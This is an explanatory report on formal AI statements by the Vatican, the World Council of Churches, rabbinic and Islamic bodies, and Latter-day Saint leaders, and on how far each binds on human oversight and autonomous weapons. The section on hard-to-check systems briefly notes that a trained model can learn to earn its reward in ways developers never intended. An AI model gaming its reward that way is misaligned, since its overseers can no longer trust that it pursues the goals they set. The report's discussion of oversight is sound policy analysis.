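# What religious institutions' formal AI statements commit to on human oversight and autonomous weapons

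## The religious statements on AI and how far each one binds

Since the early 2010s, churches, Vatican offices, rabbis and interfaith coalitions have issued formal statements on artificial intelligence and on weapons that use it. In one of the earliest, a speech on 14 November 2013, the Holy See (2013), the central government of the Catholic Church, told a UN treaty meeting in Geneva that pre-programmed systems cannot make moral judgments over life and death. The best known is *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, or formal teaching letter. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on labour in the industrial age. The Vatican published it on 25 May. It runs to about 38,000 words and covers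 education, politics, work and war, according to *‘Magnifica humanitas’* (2026), a guide by the Catholic news site The Pillar.

Many of these texts include some version of the demand that humans stay in control. How far that demand binds anyone depends on who issued it. A pope can require Catholics to take a teaching seriously, but he has no power over a defence ministry. The World Council of Churches (WCC), a Geneva-based fellowship of mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches, cannot give orders even to its own members. Statements without legal force can still have influence. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats the encyclical as an intervention in a debate that humanitarian organisations were already having, addressed to more than just Catholics.

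### Papal and Vatican documents

Popes at first wrote encyclicals only to bishops. They began writing to a wider readership with *Rerum Novarum* in 1891, according to Catholic World Report's *EWTN News explains* (2026). Leo XIV addresses his appeal to Catholics, other Christians and all people of good will.

Under church law, only the Catholics among them have any duty toward it. Canon 752 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* requires them to give "a religious submission of the intellect and will" to what a pope teaches on faith or morals, even when he does not mean the teaching to be definitive. They must also take care to avoid whatever conflicts with it. In *What Binds Us*, the canon lawyer David P. Long places this duty on a scale. Catholics must believe revealed truths, such as the Trinity, with the assent of faith, and must hold firmly to doctrines that the Church teaches definitively.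 Non-definitive teaching calls for sincere inner compliance. Encyclicals generally belong in this category, and Long also puts papal teaching on social justice there. The degree of compliance required depends on how deeply the teaching rests on earlier doctrine and how often popes have repeated it.

Canon 1365, in the Vatican's text of the penal book of the Code of Canon Law, prescribes a censure and loss of office for a person who obstinately rejects such teaching and does not retract after a warning from the Holy See or the local church authority. The offence is narrow because it consists of rejecting the teaching. A Catholic engineer who keeps writing targeting software but never disputes the encyclical has not obviously committed it.

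Long also separates doctrine from prudential judgments, in which a pope applies principles to particular social, scientific or geopolitical circumstances. Catholics should consider these judgments respectfully but need not treat them as irreformable. Papal writing about AI contains both kinds of statement. It is a moral claim that a machine should not decide to kill, but the choice of one legal instrument over another is closer to a judgment about means, and a Catholic has more room to prefer a different way to the same end. According to The Pillar, Leo describes Catholic social teaching as a process of shared discernment and not a handbook of norms.

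A doctrinal note ranks lower than an encyclical. The main one on AI is the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* of 28 January 2025, written jointly by two dicasteries (departments of the Vatican administration), one for doctrine and one for culture and education. They wrote it especially for people who pass on the faith (parents, teachers, pastors and bishops) but hoped it would also reach a broader audience. Pope Francis approved the note and ordered its publication. Canon law has a stronger form of approval, *in forma specifica*, by which a pope makes a department's document his own act, but the note's closing formula does not use those words. The note therefore has the authority of the two departments, with the pope's approval. Ignoring it brings no penalty of its own, but the duty under canon 752 still applies to any papal teaching it repeats.

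The Holy See also has standing in international law, and its diplomats take part in treaty talks, where they give speeches and can circulate written proposals or arguments, called working papers, to other delegations. Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014) reproduces one such speech, from a May 2014 meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) reports an address that Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's representative to the UN in Geneva, gave a decade later to the body that had taken over the subject. These texts are addressed to other governments, which face no legal consequence for disregarding them.

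### Councils, rabbinic and Islamic rulings, and pledges

How far a church assembly's resolution binds depends on that church's constitution. Some national synods can legislate for their own clergy and agencies, but the assembly of the World Council of Churches (WCC), which meets about every eight years, has no such power. The WCC's constitution and rules (World Council of Churches, 2023) make the assembly its supreme body but state that the council "shall not legislate for the churches". Its public statements have authority "only in the weight which they carry by their own truth and wisdom".

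Between assemblies, a central committee of about 150 people governs the council, and a smaller executive committee meets more often. Either can adopt a minute or a statement. Under the rules, member churches are expected to respond to central committee decisions that call for study or action. The central committee decides what happens if they do not, and it can suspend a church that persistently neglects the duties of membership. The wording is weaker for the executive committee, to which members should respond when it refers a matter to them for prayer, advice, information or opinion. This matters for the WCC's main text on autonomous weapons, which the executive committee adopted in November 2019. The World Council of Churches' *Faith communities take a stand against lethal autonomous weapons* describes that minute as a call on member churches to lobby their governments for a ban.

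Speeches by the council's officers are even less binding. In a June 2026 address, the central committee's moderator, Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, offered ten theses on AI, which are summarised in the World Council of Churches' *WCC central committee moderator addresses human dignity and artificial intelligence*. No committee decision backs the theses.

In Judaism, a formal statement usually takes the form of a responsum, which Rabbi Daniel Nevins explains in New Jersey Jewish News' *Thinking about AI* as a rabbi's written answer to a question of Jewish law (halakha). Nevins wrote the responsum *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019) for the Committee on Jewish Law and Standards of the Conservative movement, a denomination between Orthodox and Reform Judaism. The committee approved it 18–0 on 19 June 2019, according to the voting record at the head of the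 document. A Conservative rabbi's blog, The Ruminative Rabbi (2019), calls the committee the movement's highest legal authority. In practice, its responsa are guidance, and each congregation's rabbi has the right to decide what the law requires there. The committee has no authority over Orthodox or Reform Jews.

An Islamic legal ruling, or fatwa, is likewise an answer to a question, given by a qualified jurist or a council of them. It addresses the person who asked and, once published, anyone in the same position. Most Sunni Muslims regard a fatwa as an opinion and can consult another jurist if they doubt it, unless a court or state has given it legal force. Many Shia Muslims follow one senior cleric and treat his rulings as binding on themselves. No office can issue a ruling on AI that binds all Muslims.

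A voluntary pledge applies to the people and organisations that sign it, and a signatory that breaks it risks embarrassment rather than a court case. The Rome Call for AI Ethics is one such pledge, launched on 28 February 2020 by the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned with bioethics. Roya Institute's *The Rome Call for AI Ethics* lists technology companies such as Microsoft and IBM among the participants, along with universities and civil society groups. Companies are still joining. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) announced that the software firm signed in October 2025.

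### Whom a clause binds

A single document can hold clauses of very different force, so the rank of the document settles only part of the matter. Each clause needs sorting by whom it is supposed to move:

- the issuer, when a body promises something about its own conduct (a self-binding commitment);
- the members, when a body tells people or churches under its care what to do;
- outsiders, when a body demands something of governments, armies or companies over which it has no authority.

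Another question for each promise, instruction or demand is whether anyone has the job of checking if it had any result.

In June 2023, the WCC's central committee invited member churches and partner organisations to "advocate with their governments for swift action" on AI regulation and accountability, in a statement quoted in the World Council of Churches' *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI* (2023). The clause does not commit the council to anything about its own use of AI. It is only an invitation to members, though the council's rules do expect churches to respond. The demand for action is aimed at governments, but it reaches them only if a church takes it up. The invitation sets no deadline, does not ask churches to report back, and does not assign anyone to count how many approached their governments.

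If the committee had instead resolved to buy no AI system for its own offices without human review, and asked its auditors to report on this every year, its goal would have been much more modest than regulating AI worldwide. But the resolution would have bound the committee itself, and the auditors would have checked whether it complied.

### The main texts

Evangelical, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist bodies have produced fewer texts on the subject than the Vatican and the WCC, and several of those are joint statements. Christianity Today reported that American evangelical leaders issued a statement of principles in April 2019, hoping it would equip the church to engage with AI. Soka Gakkai International, a lay Buddhist organisation, joined the WCC and the Catholic peace group Pax Christi Northern California in a statement against fully autonomous weapons (Ekklesia, 2021). The World Council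 of Churches (2023) publicised another joint statement in May 2023. The clearest case of Muslim backing is a 2023 interfaith statement, an appeal rather than a fatwa, that Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups joined. Human Rights Watch mentions it in *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026).

More recent texts often bring together different religious traditions or include secular signatories. The World Council of Churches (WCC) and five Christian communions published a communique after 45 church leaders, theologians and academics met in South Korea (WCC, *Faith leaders call for "spiritual revolution" to counter AI-driven global inequality*, 2025). Christian and Jewish leaders signed a joint statement in Rome (Christian Daily, *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*). In June 2026 the WCC signed a civil society statement on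 AI in warfare (Independent Catholic News, *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*); Palombaro counted 226 signatories (*Joint declaration signed in Geneva against use of AI in warfare*, 2026). At Rome's city hall a month later, Nobel laureates, former heads of state and religious leaders signed a declaration inspired by Leo's encyclical, according to Inter Press Service (2026).

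| Date | Text | Issuer | Type | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Nov 2013 | Statement on lethal autonomous weapons and drones | Holy See | Diplomatic statement | Governments in UN weapons talks |
| May 2014 | Address to the meeting of experts | Holy See | Diplomatic statement | Governments in UN weapons talks |
| Apr 2019 | Evangelical Statement of Principles on AI | American evangelical leaders | Statement of principles | The church |
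| 19 June 2019 | *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* | Committee on Jewish Law and Standards | Rabbinic responsum | Conservative rabbis and congregations |
| 25 Nov 2019 | Minute on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems | WCC executive committee | Council minute | Member churches |
| 28 Feb 2020 | Rome Call for AI Ethics | Pontifical Academy for Life | Voluntary pledge | Signatories |
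| Feb 2021 | *A Plea for Preserving Our Shared Humanity* | WCC, Pax Christi Northern California, Soka Gakkai International | Joint statement | General appeal |
| May 2023 | Statement on autonomous weapons | WCC and partners | Joint statement | UN member states and others who shape policy |
| 2023 | Interfaith statement | Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups | Joint statement | General appeal |
| June 2023 | Statement on the Unregulated Development of Artificial Intelligence | WCC central committee | Council statement | Member churches and partners |
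| Mar 2024 | Statement to the Group of Governmental Experts | Holy See | Diplomatic statement | Governments in UN weapons talks |
| 28 Jan 2025 | *Antiqua et Nova* | Two Vatican dicasteries | Doctrinal note | Parents, teachers, pastors, bishops; a wider audience |
| Sept 2025 | Communique on AI | WCC and five Christian communions | Theological communique | General appeal |
| Reported Nov 2025 | Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence | Christian and Jewish leaders | Joint statement | Those who develop and deploy AI |
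| Signed 15 May, published 25 May 2026 | *Magnifica Humanitas* | Pope Leo XIV | Encyclical | Catholics, other Christians, all people of good will |
| 15 June 2026 | Statement on AI in warfare | 226 signatories, including the WCC | Joint statement | Technology companies and governments |
| July 2026 | Rome Declaration for a Disarmed and Disarming Peace | Laureates, former leaders, scientists, religious leaders | Joint declaration | General appeal |

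### Autonomous weapons, human control and the treaty talks

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. After someone launches the weapon, its sensors search an area, and its software compares what they detect with a stored description of a target. The weapon strikes when the two match. The person who launched it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when.

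Military writers distinguish between having a human "in the loop" and "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the software finds a target, but the weapon fires only if an operator approves that particular attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself unless an operator who is watching calls it off. A weapon supervised in this way still fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, because it needs no further human act to strike. An operator who supervises many weapons at once, with seconds to react, may be unable in practice to call off an attack.

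Human approval can also be a mere formality, as when an officer accepts a long list of computer-generated targets at a few seconds apiece. Software that draws up such lists for a human to approve is a decision-support system and falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, so a ban on autonomous weapons alone would not cover it. The civil society statement of June 2026 addresses such software separately by calling for a halt to the use of AI in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

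These cases lack what is usually called "meaningful human control", in which a person understands the use of force, decides on it and can stop it. Campaigners coined the phrase and some governments later adopted it, as Jerry Pillay, general secretary of the World Council of Churches, explained in *WCC general secretary address at the Religions for Peace 2026 International Council* (2026). Pillay says that humans must be able to interrupt a system at any stage, operators must fully understand its capabilities, limits and likely consequences, and people must remain responsible for harm. The phrase's exact meaning is still disputed. A supervising operator with a working stop button might satisfy the first requirement, but full understanding is harder to achieve, especially with software whose makers cannot entirely predict its behaviour.

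The main forum for this dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its member states began informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014. In December 2016 they decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which the World Council of Churches (WCC) had lobbied for (*Action now to stop killer robots in future*). The group discusses and drafts possible rules, and the member states decide whether to adopt them. In 2019 they adopted guiding principles from the group, one of which reflected the growing attention to human control, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can hold up a new protocol. The Holy See is a party to the treaty and takes part on the same footing as states. The WCC and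 other religious organisations can speak and hold side events, but have no say in the decision.

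## What the statements ask for in human oversight of civilian AI

Most AI systems have civilian uses, such as reading scans in hospitals, assessing borrowers at banks and tutoring pupils in schools. Human oversight means that people can check, correct or stop such a system. Most of the religious texts on AI ask for some form of this oversight, but they differ in whom they ask, and few explain how to carry it out.

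### Systems that are hard to check

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV describes AI systems as "cultivated" rather than "built", and as poorly understood. This is a fair account of how companies make them. An engineer who writes a payroll program specifies each step and can later find the step that failed. The developers of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, choose the data and write a training procedure, which gradually adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model's outputs score well. Usually nobody can explain what a particular setting does.

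An inspector therefore cannot read through a model as if it were a program and confirm that it lacks a dangerous behaviour. The inspector mostly has to test it by giving it inputs and observing the outputs, and the tests cover only a small part of the inputs it will receive in use.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* raised the same difficulty sixteen months earlier. It notes that very deep neural networks make it hard to understand how a system reached its answer, and that no single person can oversee all the data such systems use. No. 45 warns that, as models get better at learning independently, people's ability to keep control over them "may effectively diminish". The same paragraph offers the reassurance that AI systems ultimately pursue goals humans have assigned to them. This is doubtful for trained systems, because developers reward certain outputs and a model can learn to earn the reward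 in a way they never intended.

Leo asks for independent oversight, legal frameworks and a slower pace where needed. These requests fit his diagnosis, since a company that tests its own product has a commercial reason to find it ready, and testing a poorly understood system properly takes time. He also calls for "disarming" AI as an aim, but his other requests give legislators something to draft.

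Leo's encyclical drew support from outside the Catholic Church the day after it was published. In the World Council of Churches' *What kind of world are we hoping to build?* (2026), the moderator, Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, expressed gratitude for the encyclical, and the council commended it to all people. Neither this praise nor Bedford-Strohm's ten theses on AI commits any member church to the pope's requests.

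### Keeping the decision with a person

One demand is that a human make the final decision. The Vatican's note argues that only a person is a moral agent, able to choose freely and accept the consequences, so "ultimate responsibility" for decisions made with AI has to stay with human decision-makers, with accountability at each stage. This responsibility starts with those who develop and manage a system, but users share it because they have chosen to delegate something to the machine.

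*Antiqua et Nova* sets different limits on delegating to AI for different subjects. At work, it says, AI should assist human judgment and not replace it. On algorithms that judge people by their past behaviour, it quotes Pope Francis's advice to be "cautious about delegating judgments". It says that decisions about a patient's treatment "should never be delegated to AI" (no. 74).

A hospital could already apply most of no. 74. The note welcomes AI as an aid to diagnosis, so software may flag a shadow on a scan, but a doctor must choose the treatment. Some insulin pumps are a harder case because they measure a patient's blood sugar and adjust the dose without anyone approving each change. Read literally, the rule would forbid them. A more sensible reading is that the doctor made the treatment decision by prescribing the pump, but the rule's effect then depends largely on how much a doctor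 can decide in advance. The rule also does not prevent a tired doctor from accepting every suggestion on the screen, much as an officer may approve a list of targets without checking it. The note warns users against becoming overly dependent on AI but does not propose a way to detect this, such as measuring how often doctors overrule the software.

In 2019, the Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission released a statement of principles on AI by American evangelicals, with about 65 initial endorsers. Article 3, quoted in Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), approves of using AI to "inform and aid" human reasoning and moral decisions, but denies that humans "can or should cede our moral accountability or responsibilities" to any AI.

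The words "can or should" in Article 3 combine two claims, that people cannot give up moral responsibility and that they should not. If they cannot, a bank that lets software refuse loans still answers for every refusal, but it need not stop using the software. Article 3 therefore permits much automation so long as somebody remains answerable, whereas no. 74 of the Vatican note rules out one kind of automation.

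The Conservative Jewish responsum of 2019 falls between the two. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary on his website, Nevins concludes that machines may help people make and carry out momentous decisions, but "a human must remain responsible, especially for matters of life and death".

Nevins also examines how people come to delegate without quite deciding to. His example is the Sabbath, when Jewish law forbids many kinds of work. Many observant Jews accept that saying "I am cold" doesn't break the rule, even if a non-Jewish friend responds by turning up the heating. Using a voice-controlled thermostat seems similar. But by that reasoning, a person could spend the Sabbath ordering food, summoning a driverless car and doing business by voice, without once "acting" in a forbidden way. Nevins would allow spoken commands that make a machine complete work only when they serve a positive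 religious duty, such as caring for people's comfort and dignity. His concern is ritual, but people can hand over other activities in the same way, through a series of steps that each seem harmless.

### Calls for laws and regulators

Individual users and doctors cannot oversee an industry, so several bodies also turn to governments. Pope Francis made the most ambitious request, urging nations to adopt "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI "in its many forms", according to *AI must serve human potential, not compete against it, pope says*, from the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB). He left domestic regulation to each country and wanted international organisations to help countries reach agreements and coordinate their enforcement. He hoped that regulation would encourage good practice as well as prevent harm.

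*Antiqua et Nova*, a note issued by Vatican departments, asks for regulatory frameworks that keep "all legal entities" accountable for their use of AI and its consequences. It also asks for careful regulation of AI-generated fake media. On surveillance, it says "appropriate regulators" should watch for overreach, to ensure transparency and public accountability, but does not name them. Its conclusion divides the work among users, families, civil society, companies, governments and international organisations, each at its proper level. This follows the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, by which a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do well. The principle is a sensible way to divide tasks, but *Antiqua et Nova* does not specify which tasks belong to whom.

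In a June 2023 statement quoted by Orthodox Times, the World Council of Churches' central committee complained of "the absence of effective regulation" for a fast-developing technology. The committee acknowledged that narrowly constrained uses of AI were already proving useful. It invited member churches to lobby their governments and to study the ethics of AI through their theological colleges. The second request is easier to fulfil because churches run many of those colleges.

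In the same month the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution titled *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. In it, the convention asks leaders in government, business and civic life to take great care in how they build, use and regulate these technologies. It encourages users to be honest and transparent, and never to deceive others for unjust gain or power. It also says that human dignity must be central to any regulation.

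A former head of the convention's ethics commission explains in The Christian Post (2023) that resolutions like this one do not bind the conscience of any Southern Baptist person or body, but are a serious indication of where Southern Baptists agree. The commission kept a book of past resolutions for use in its own work, so a vote like this one can at least guide the convention's staff. In June 2026, the messengers passed another resolution, on the importance of in-person church amid the growth of technology, Baptist Messenger (2026) reports.

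Other American churches have moved in the same direction. An issue paper on AI from the ELCA, the country's largest Lutheran church, urges caution and oversight, and opens by quoting Pope Francis on the need for "proper human control" over the choices AI programs make. In the Episcopal Church, Laura Curlin proposed a resolution titled *Support Regulations on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to the General Convention, the church's national legislature.

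Muslim jurists started from a different place. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy is a council of scholars of Islamic law (fiqh) under the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of mainly Muslim states. At its session in Doha in May 2025 it adopted the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The default ruling is that people may develop and use AI, subject to six conditions:

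- its purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful;
- it must bring benefit and prevent harm;
- it must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols;
- it must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms;
- it must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation;
- its use must be honest, properly documented and transparent.

None of these conditions requires a human to approve a decision or be able to stop a system. A jurist could derive such a duty from the condition about preventing harm, but the academy did not. It recommended a study of whether Islamic law should grant AI legal personality. Companies already have legal personality, which lets them own property and be sued, so the question is separate from whether a machine can be a moral agent. Still, the academy left open a question that the Vatican and the evangelicals would probably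 approach much more warily.

### Who chooses the values

In no. 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo argues that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people choose the values. Researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. Leo's objection would apply even if oversight succeeded and a system did exactly what its developers wanted.

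A developer has to give a model some standard of good behaviour, in written principles or by rating sample answers. The standard has to cover a question about abortion, a request for help with organising a strike, and a teenager who wants to hide something from her parents. People disagree about all of these, and the phrase "human values" does not settle them, so somebody has to choose. At present that is mostly the staff of the companies that train the models, and their choice shapes the answers millions of users receive. Better alignment techniques do not help with this, since they only make the model follow the chosen standard more faithfully.

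This is not an argument against alignment research, since a model that ignores its developers' instructions is dangerous whoever wrote them. But Leo argues that even after engineers solve that problem, the problem of who holds power remains. *Antiqua et Nova* had already laid much of the groundwork for this argument. It observes that technological products reflect the worldview of their developers, owners, users and regulators. It also raises concerns about a few powerful companies controlling the main uses of AI, and about their capacity to manipulate consciences and the democratic process.

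Nevins gives the example of a driverless car that, in an accident, can protect either its passengers or people in the street. Ancient rabbis debated a related question about human beings. Rabbi Akiva's principle puts one's own life first, while Ben Petora's view favors altruism. Nevins notes that Akiva's principle is well established in Jewish law and suggests that cars might therefore give priority to their occupants, though designers should make them spare bystanders whenever possible. But he also observes that programmers can build in whatever ethical approach they prefer. The manufacturer's choice then applies to every pedestrian its cars pass, including those who agree with Ben Petora.

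The argument in no. 107 is stronger as a case for checks on those who choose an AI's values than as a claim that letting more people choose guarantees better values. Majorities can be wrong, and the Catholic Church does not believe that a vote decides what is moral. A worldwide poll on how chatbots should behave could produce results that a pope would reject. But when a handful of people choose, their mistakes reach everyone and nobody else has the standing to correct them. Independent oversight and law, which Leo also requests, would give outsiders that standing even if company staff still wrote the first draft of the values.

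Other religious bodies have also sought a say over AI. The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO) and Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority produced the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World*, which representatives of 53 member countries approved in March 2025 and a journal republished in 2026. At the Fiqh Academy's session two months after the approval, participants presented the charter as a remedy for international charters that "do not fully reflect Islamic values". Their complaint resembles Leo's, but a charter written by an intergovernmental body and a state agency shifts the choice from companies largely to governments, so whether ordinary Muslims gain any influence depends on their government.

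The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints wants AI models tested on how they portray religion. At a Vatican City meeting in October 2025, Elder Gerrit W. Gong, one of its senior leaders, repeated a call for a "Faith and Ethics AI Evaluation", according to the Church's *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wants models to portray faith traditions accurately and respectfully, because more and more people ask AI about belief. People who don't work for the developer could run such a test and publish the scores. The test would show whether a chatbot misrepresents Mormons or Muslims, but not whether it is safe in other respects.

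### Rules for their own use of AI

Religious bodies write much more precisely when they regulate themselves. Vatican City State, the small territory the pope rules, issued a decree on AI that took effect on 1 January 2025. The state describes this as the first time that its administration, the Governorate, has regulated the technology. The decree's key principle, that technological innovation should never "overtake or replace human beings", is as broad as anything in the encyclicals, but some of the decree's rules are narrow enough to enforce.

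The plainest requirement concerns the courts. Under Vatican City's decree, interpreting the law, analysing the facts and evidence of a case, and deciding on a sentence are tasks "reserved exclusively for the magistrate", according to The Good Newsroom's *Vatican City State Puts AI Guidelines in Place* (2025). A judge there who let a chatbot weigh the evidence would be breaking a rule that a lawyer could cite. The 13-page decree also bans a list of practices, including uses of AI that cause discrimination or physical or psychological harm, as Texas Catholic reports.

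The decree also sets up a commission to oversee the rules. The Catholic Virginian's *Vatican City State puts AI guidelines in place* lists its tasks as drafting the implementing laws, giving opinions on the use of AI systems, and monitoring those systems and their effect on individuals, employment and the environment. Vatican City State announced that the commission's five members include officials from its legal office, its telecommunications and information systems directorate, and its security and civil protection services. They should know the systems well, but they work for the state whose systems they monitor, and some probably work in the offices that run them. The commission therefore falls short of the independent oversight that Leo recommends to others.

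The decree's reach is also small. Mares points out in *A look at Vatican City's new artificial intelligence law* that it applies to the institutions of Vatican City State, not to the entire Roman Curia, the Catholic Church's central administration. It does not cover a Catholic hospital in Chicago or Manila. For such a hospital, the ban on delegating treatment decisions remains a moral teaching unless a bishop, a religious order or the hospital's board writes it into policy.

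The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Principles for Church Use of Artificial Intelligence*, last updated in February 2026, goes further into daily practice than most of the statements. It applies to the church's workforce. An internal AI working group reviews every public-facing use, and few of the other texts name a body with such a defined job. The church promises that people will know when they are dealing with AI and that staff will regularly test and review outputs for accuracy and truthfulness. For internal uses, employees themselves consider how the principles apply, which is a much lighter check.

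Gong described further limits at a conference in Salt Lake City in November 2025 (Deseret News, 2025). The church does not use AI-generated images of Heavenly Father or Jesus Christ and will not clone its leaders' voices. It generally avoids other AI-generated images and labels any exceptions. It asks speakers at its general conference, where leaders address the whole church, not to use AI for first drafts or final versions of their talks. It will try to avoid wording that suggests AI has emotions, judgment or moral agency. Every department at headquarters is looking for ways to use AI, and Gong did not present these limits as a rejection of the technology.

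In December 2025, the church added a section on AI for members to its General Handbook. AI may help with research, editing and translation, but it cannot replace the individual work of preparing a talk or a blessing. Local leaders should not rely on it to advise members on medical, financial, legal or other sensitive matters. Nobody should enter confidential records into AI tools that the church does not provide or manage. An ordinary congregation can follow all these instructions, and leaders can check their own compliance.

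Members may not all agree with the stricter advice. Researchers Matthew Miles and Peter Cardon told the November conference that the Latter-day Saints they surveyed fell into three groups, and that in each group between 48% and 80% thought AI was appropriate for preparing a talk or lesson. Gong had said that such talks are best prepared without AI. The answers do not show disobedience, because the survey came before the handbook section, and that section permits AI for research and editing.

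Rules for the church's workforce would not obviously apply to LDSBot, a foundation's chatbot that answers questions about the church. Josh Coates of the B.H. Roberts Foundation created it, and it had held about 900,000 conversations by the time of the conference.

In May 2026 a leader from another faith told Gong that the Latter-day Saint guidelines are "very specific about what the purposes of AI are", according to Deseret News (2026). The church owns that newspaper, which had reason to print the compliment, but a comparison with the other texts supports it. The guidelines are specific about talks, images, records and pastoral advice, but contain little on how a company should build or release a powerful model.

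### How specific the texts are about advanced AI

Someone drafting safety rules for the most capable AI systems would look for at least four things in these documents:

- a capability threshold, meaning a measured level of ability, such as skill at hacking, at which stricter safeguards apply;
- testing by outsiders before a company releases a system;
- a person or body with the power to shut a system down;
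- some treatment of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced system.

Loss of control gets the most attention. Besides the warning in no. 45, the Vatican note reports that some researchers see an "existential risk" in AI because it could act in ways that threaten whole regions or humanity itself. The note raises this risk in its discussion of war and calls for "serious attention" to it. The next paragraph ranks it below the misuse of AI by people with malicious intentions, which the note considers a more immediate danger. A regulator who accepted that ranking would put criminals and hostile governments first, and might spend less on research into systems that can't be controlled even when nobody is misusing them.

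Both Baptist-led texts offer theological reassurance about the distant future. The signatories of the 2019 statement say they "do not fear what is to come" (quoted in Christianity Today), because nothing humans create can thwart God's plan or replace humanity as the bearers of God's image. The Southern Baptist Convention expects AI to surpass human ability in particular ways and warns of "dangerous and dehumanizing outcomes", but it ends by confessing that no technology can usurp God's sovereignty. A believer can hold all this and still want strict safety rules, but neither text makes that point, and a reader could conclude that the worst outcomes are impossible.

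In February 2026, the World Council of Churches held a webinar on how faith communities should respond to the risks of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would match or exceed human ability across most tasks. One speaker, the technology ethicist Brian Green, gave examples of the kind of oversight that keeps technological products safe and reliable (World Council of Churches, 2026). No governing body of the council adopted anything as a result of the discussion.

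*Antiqua et Nova* comes close to asking for testing before release. Quoting Francis, the Vatican departments treat human dignity and fraternity as "indisputable criteria" for evaluating technologies "before they are employed". That is the right time to evaluate them, but the departments do not name an evaluator or a consequence for failing. In no. 110, they accept that some effects will be unpredictable at first and ask for appropriate responses as these effects become clearer. That works for a biased hiring tool, which a company can withdraw, but it would be a poor plan for a system that could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed. Leo's independent oversight would suit such a system better if it began before release.

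The other two items, a capability threshold and the power to shut down a dangerous civilian system, are harder to find. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Southern Baptist resolution, the Fiqh Academy's resolution and the Latter-day Saint principles contain neither. Jerry Pillay's demand that people be able to interrupt a system at any stage was about weapons. Leo wants a slower pace "where needed", which requires that somebody can tell when it is needed. A threshold is one way to decide that before a company has a finished product it is eager to sell.

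### Are principles enough?

Sympathetic readers have complained about this vagueness since 2019. David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of the group AI and Faith, welcomed the evangelical statement as pioneering but told Christianity Today that it was "less strong on the practical issues posed by cutting edge technology". In the Wall Street Journal's *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019), an AI scientist and evangelical found the document "disappointing". He was still glad that religious leaders had taken up the subject and thought scientists should not be the only ones with a say.

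People who behave quite differently can all claim to follow a very general principle. In their resolution, the Southern Baptists ask for "the utmost care and discernment". One company might have outsiders test a new model for six months, and another might release one after a week of checks by its own staff. Both could say they had been careful, and a Southern Baptist working at either company could not use the resolution to show otherwise.

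Defenders answer that religious bodies should state principles and leave others to turn them into rules. Tripp Parker, a machine learning leader at Amazon who reviewed the evangelical statement before publication, praised it for "staying in its lane" and not trying to be a technical paper. The Vatican departments likewise offer their observations on particular fields as a contribution to dialogue and do not claim to be exhaustive. A church has no special knowledge of how to measure a model's hacking ability, and it would lose credibility if it got the number wrong.

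Detailed rules also go out of date. Nevins's 2019 responsum dealt at length with driverless cars and other autonomous machines. Four years later, in New Jersey Jewish News, he admitted that the new language models had surprised even people who had been thinking about the subject for years. His principle that a human must remain responsible applied to chatbots as readily as to cars, but technical standards written in 2019 would probably have needed rewriting.

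This is a good defence of leaving out numbers, but it assumes that someone will turn the principles into specific rules. In Vatican City, the same authority issued the principles, appointed a commission and planned laws to follow. The World Council of Churches has no such arrangement with national parliaments, which may not act on a church's general appeal.

A rule can be specific without being technical. Under the rule "No company should release a powerful model until an independent body has tested it", experts would choose the tests, but anyone could see whether a company had complied. The Vatican departments set this kind of rule when they barred AI from deciding a patient's treatment, as did the Latter-day Saints when they told local leaders not to rely on AI for medical or legal advice.

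## The Holy See's position on autonomous weapons

The Holy See is more specific about weapons than about civilian AI. By November 2026 it was asking governments for an immediate moratorium on autonomous weapons and a treaty, and it had named the kinds of weapon the treaty should prohibit. Its moral argument has changed little since 2014, but its legal requests have become more detailed and, in one respect, narrower.

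### From a speech to a request for a treaty

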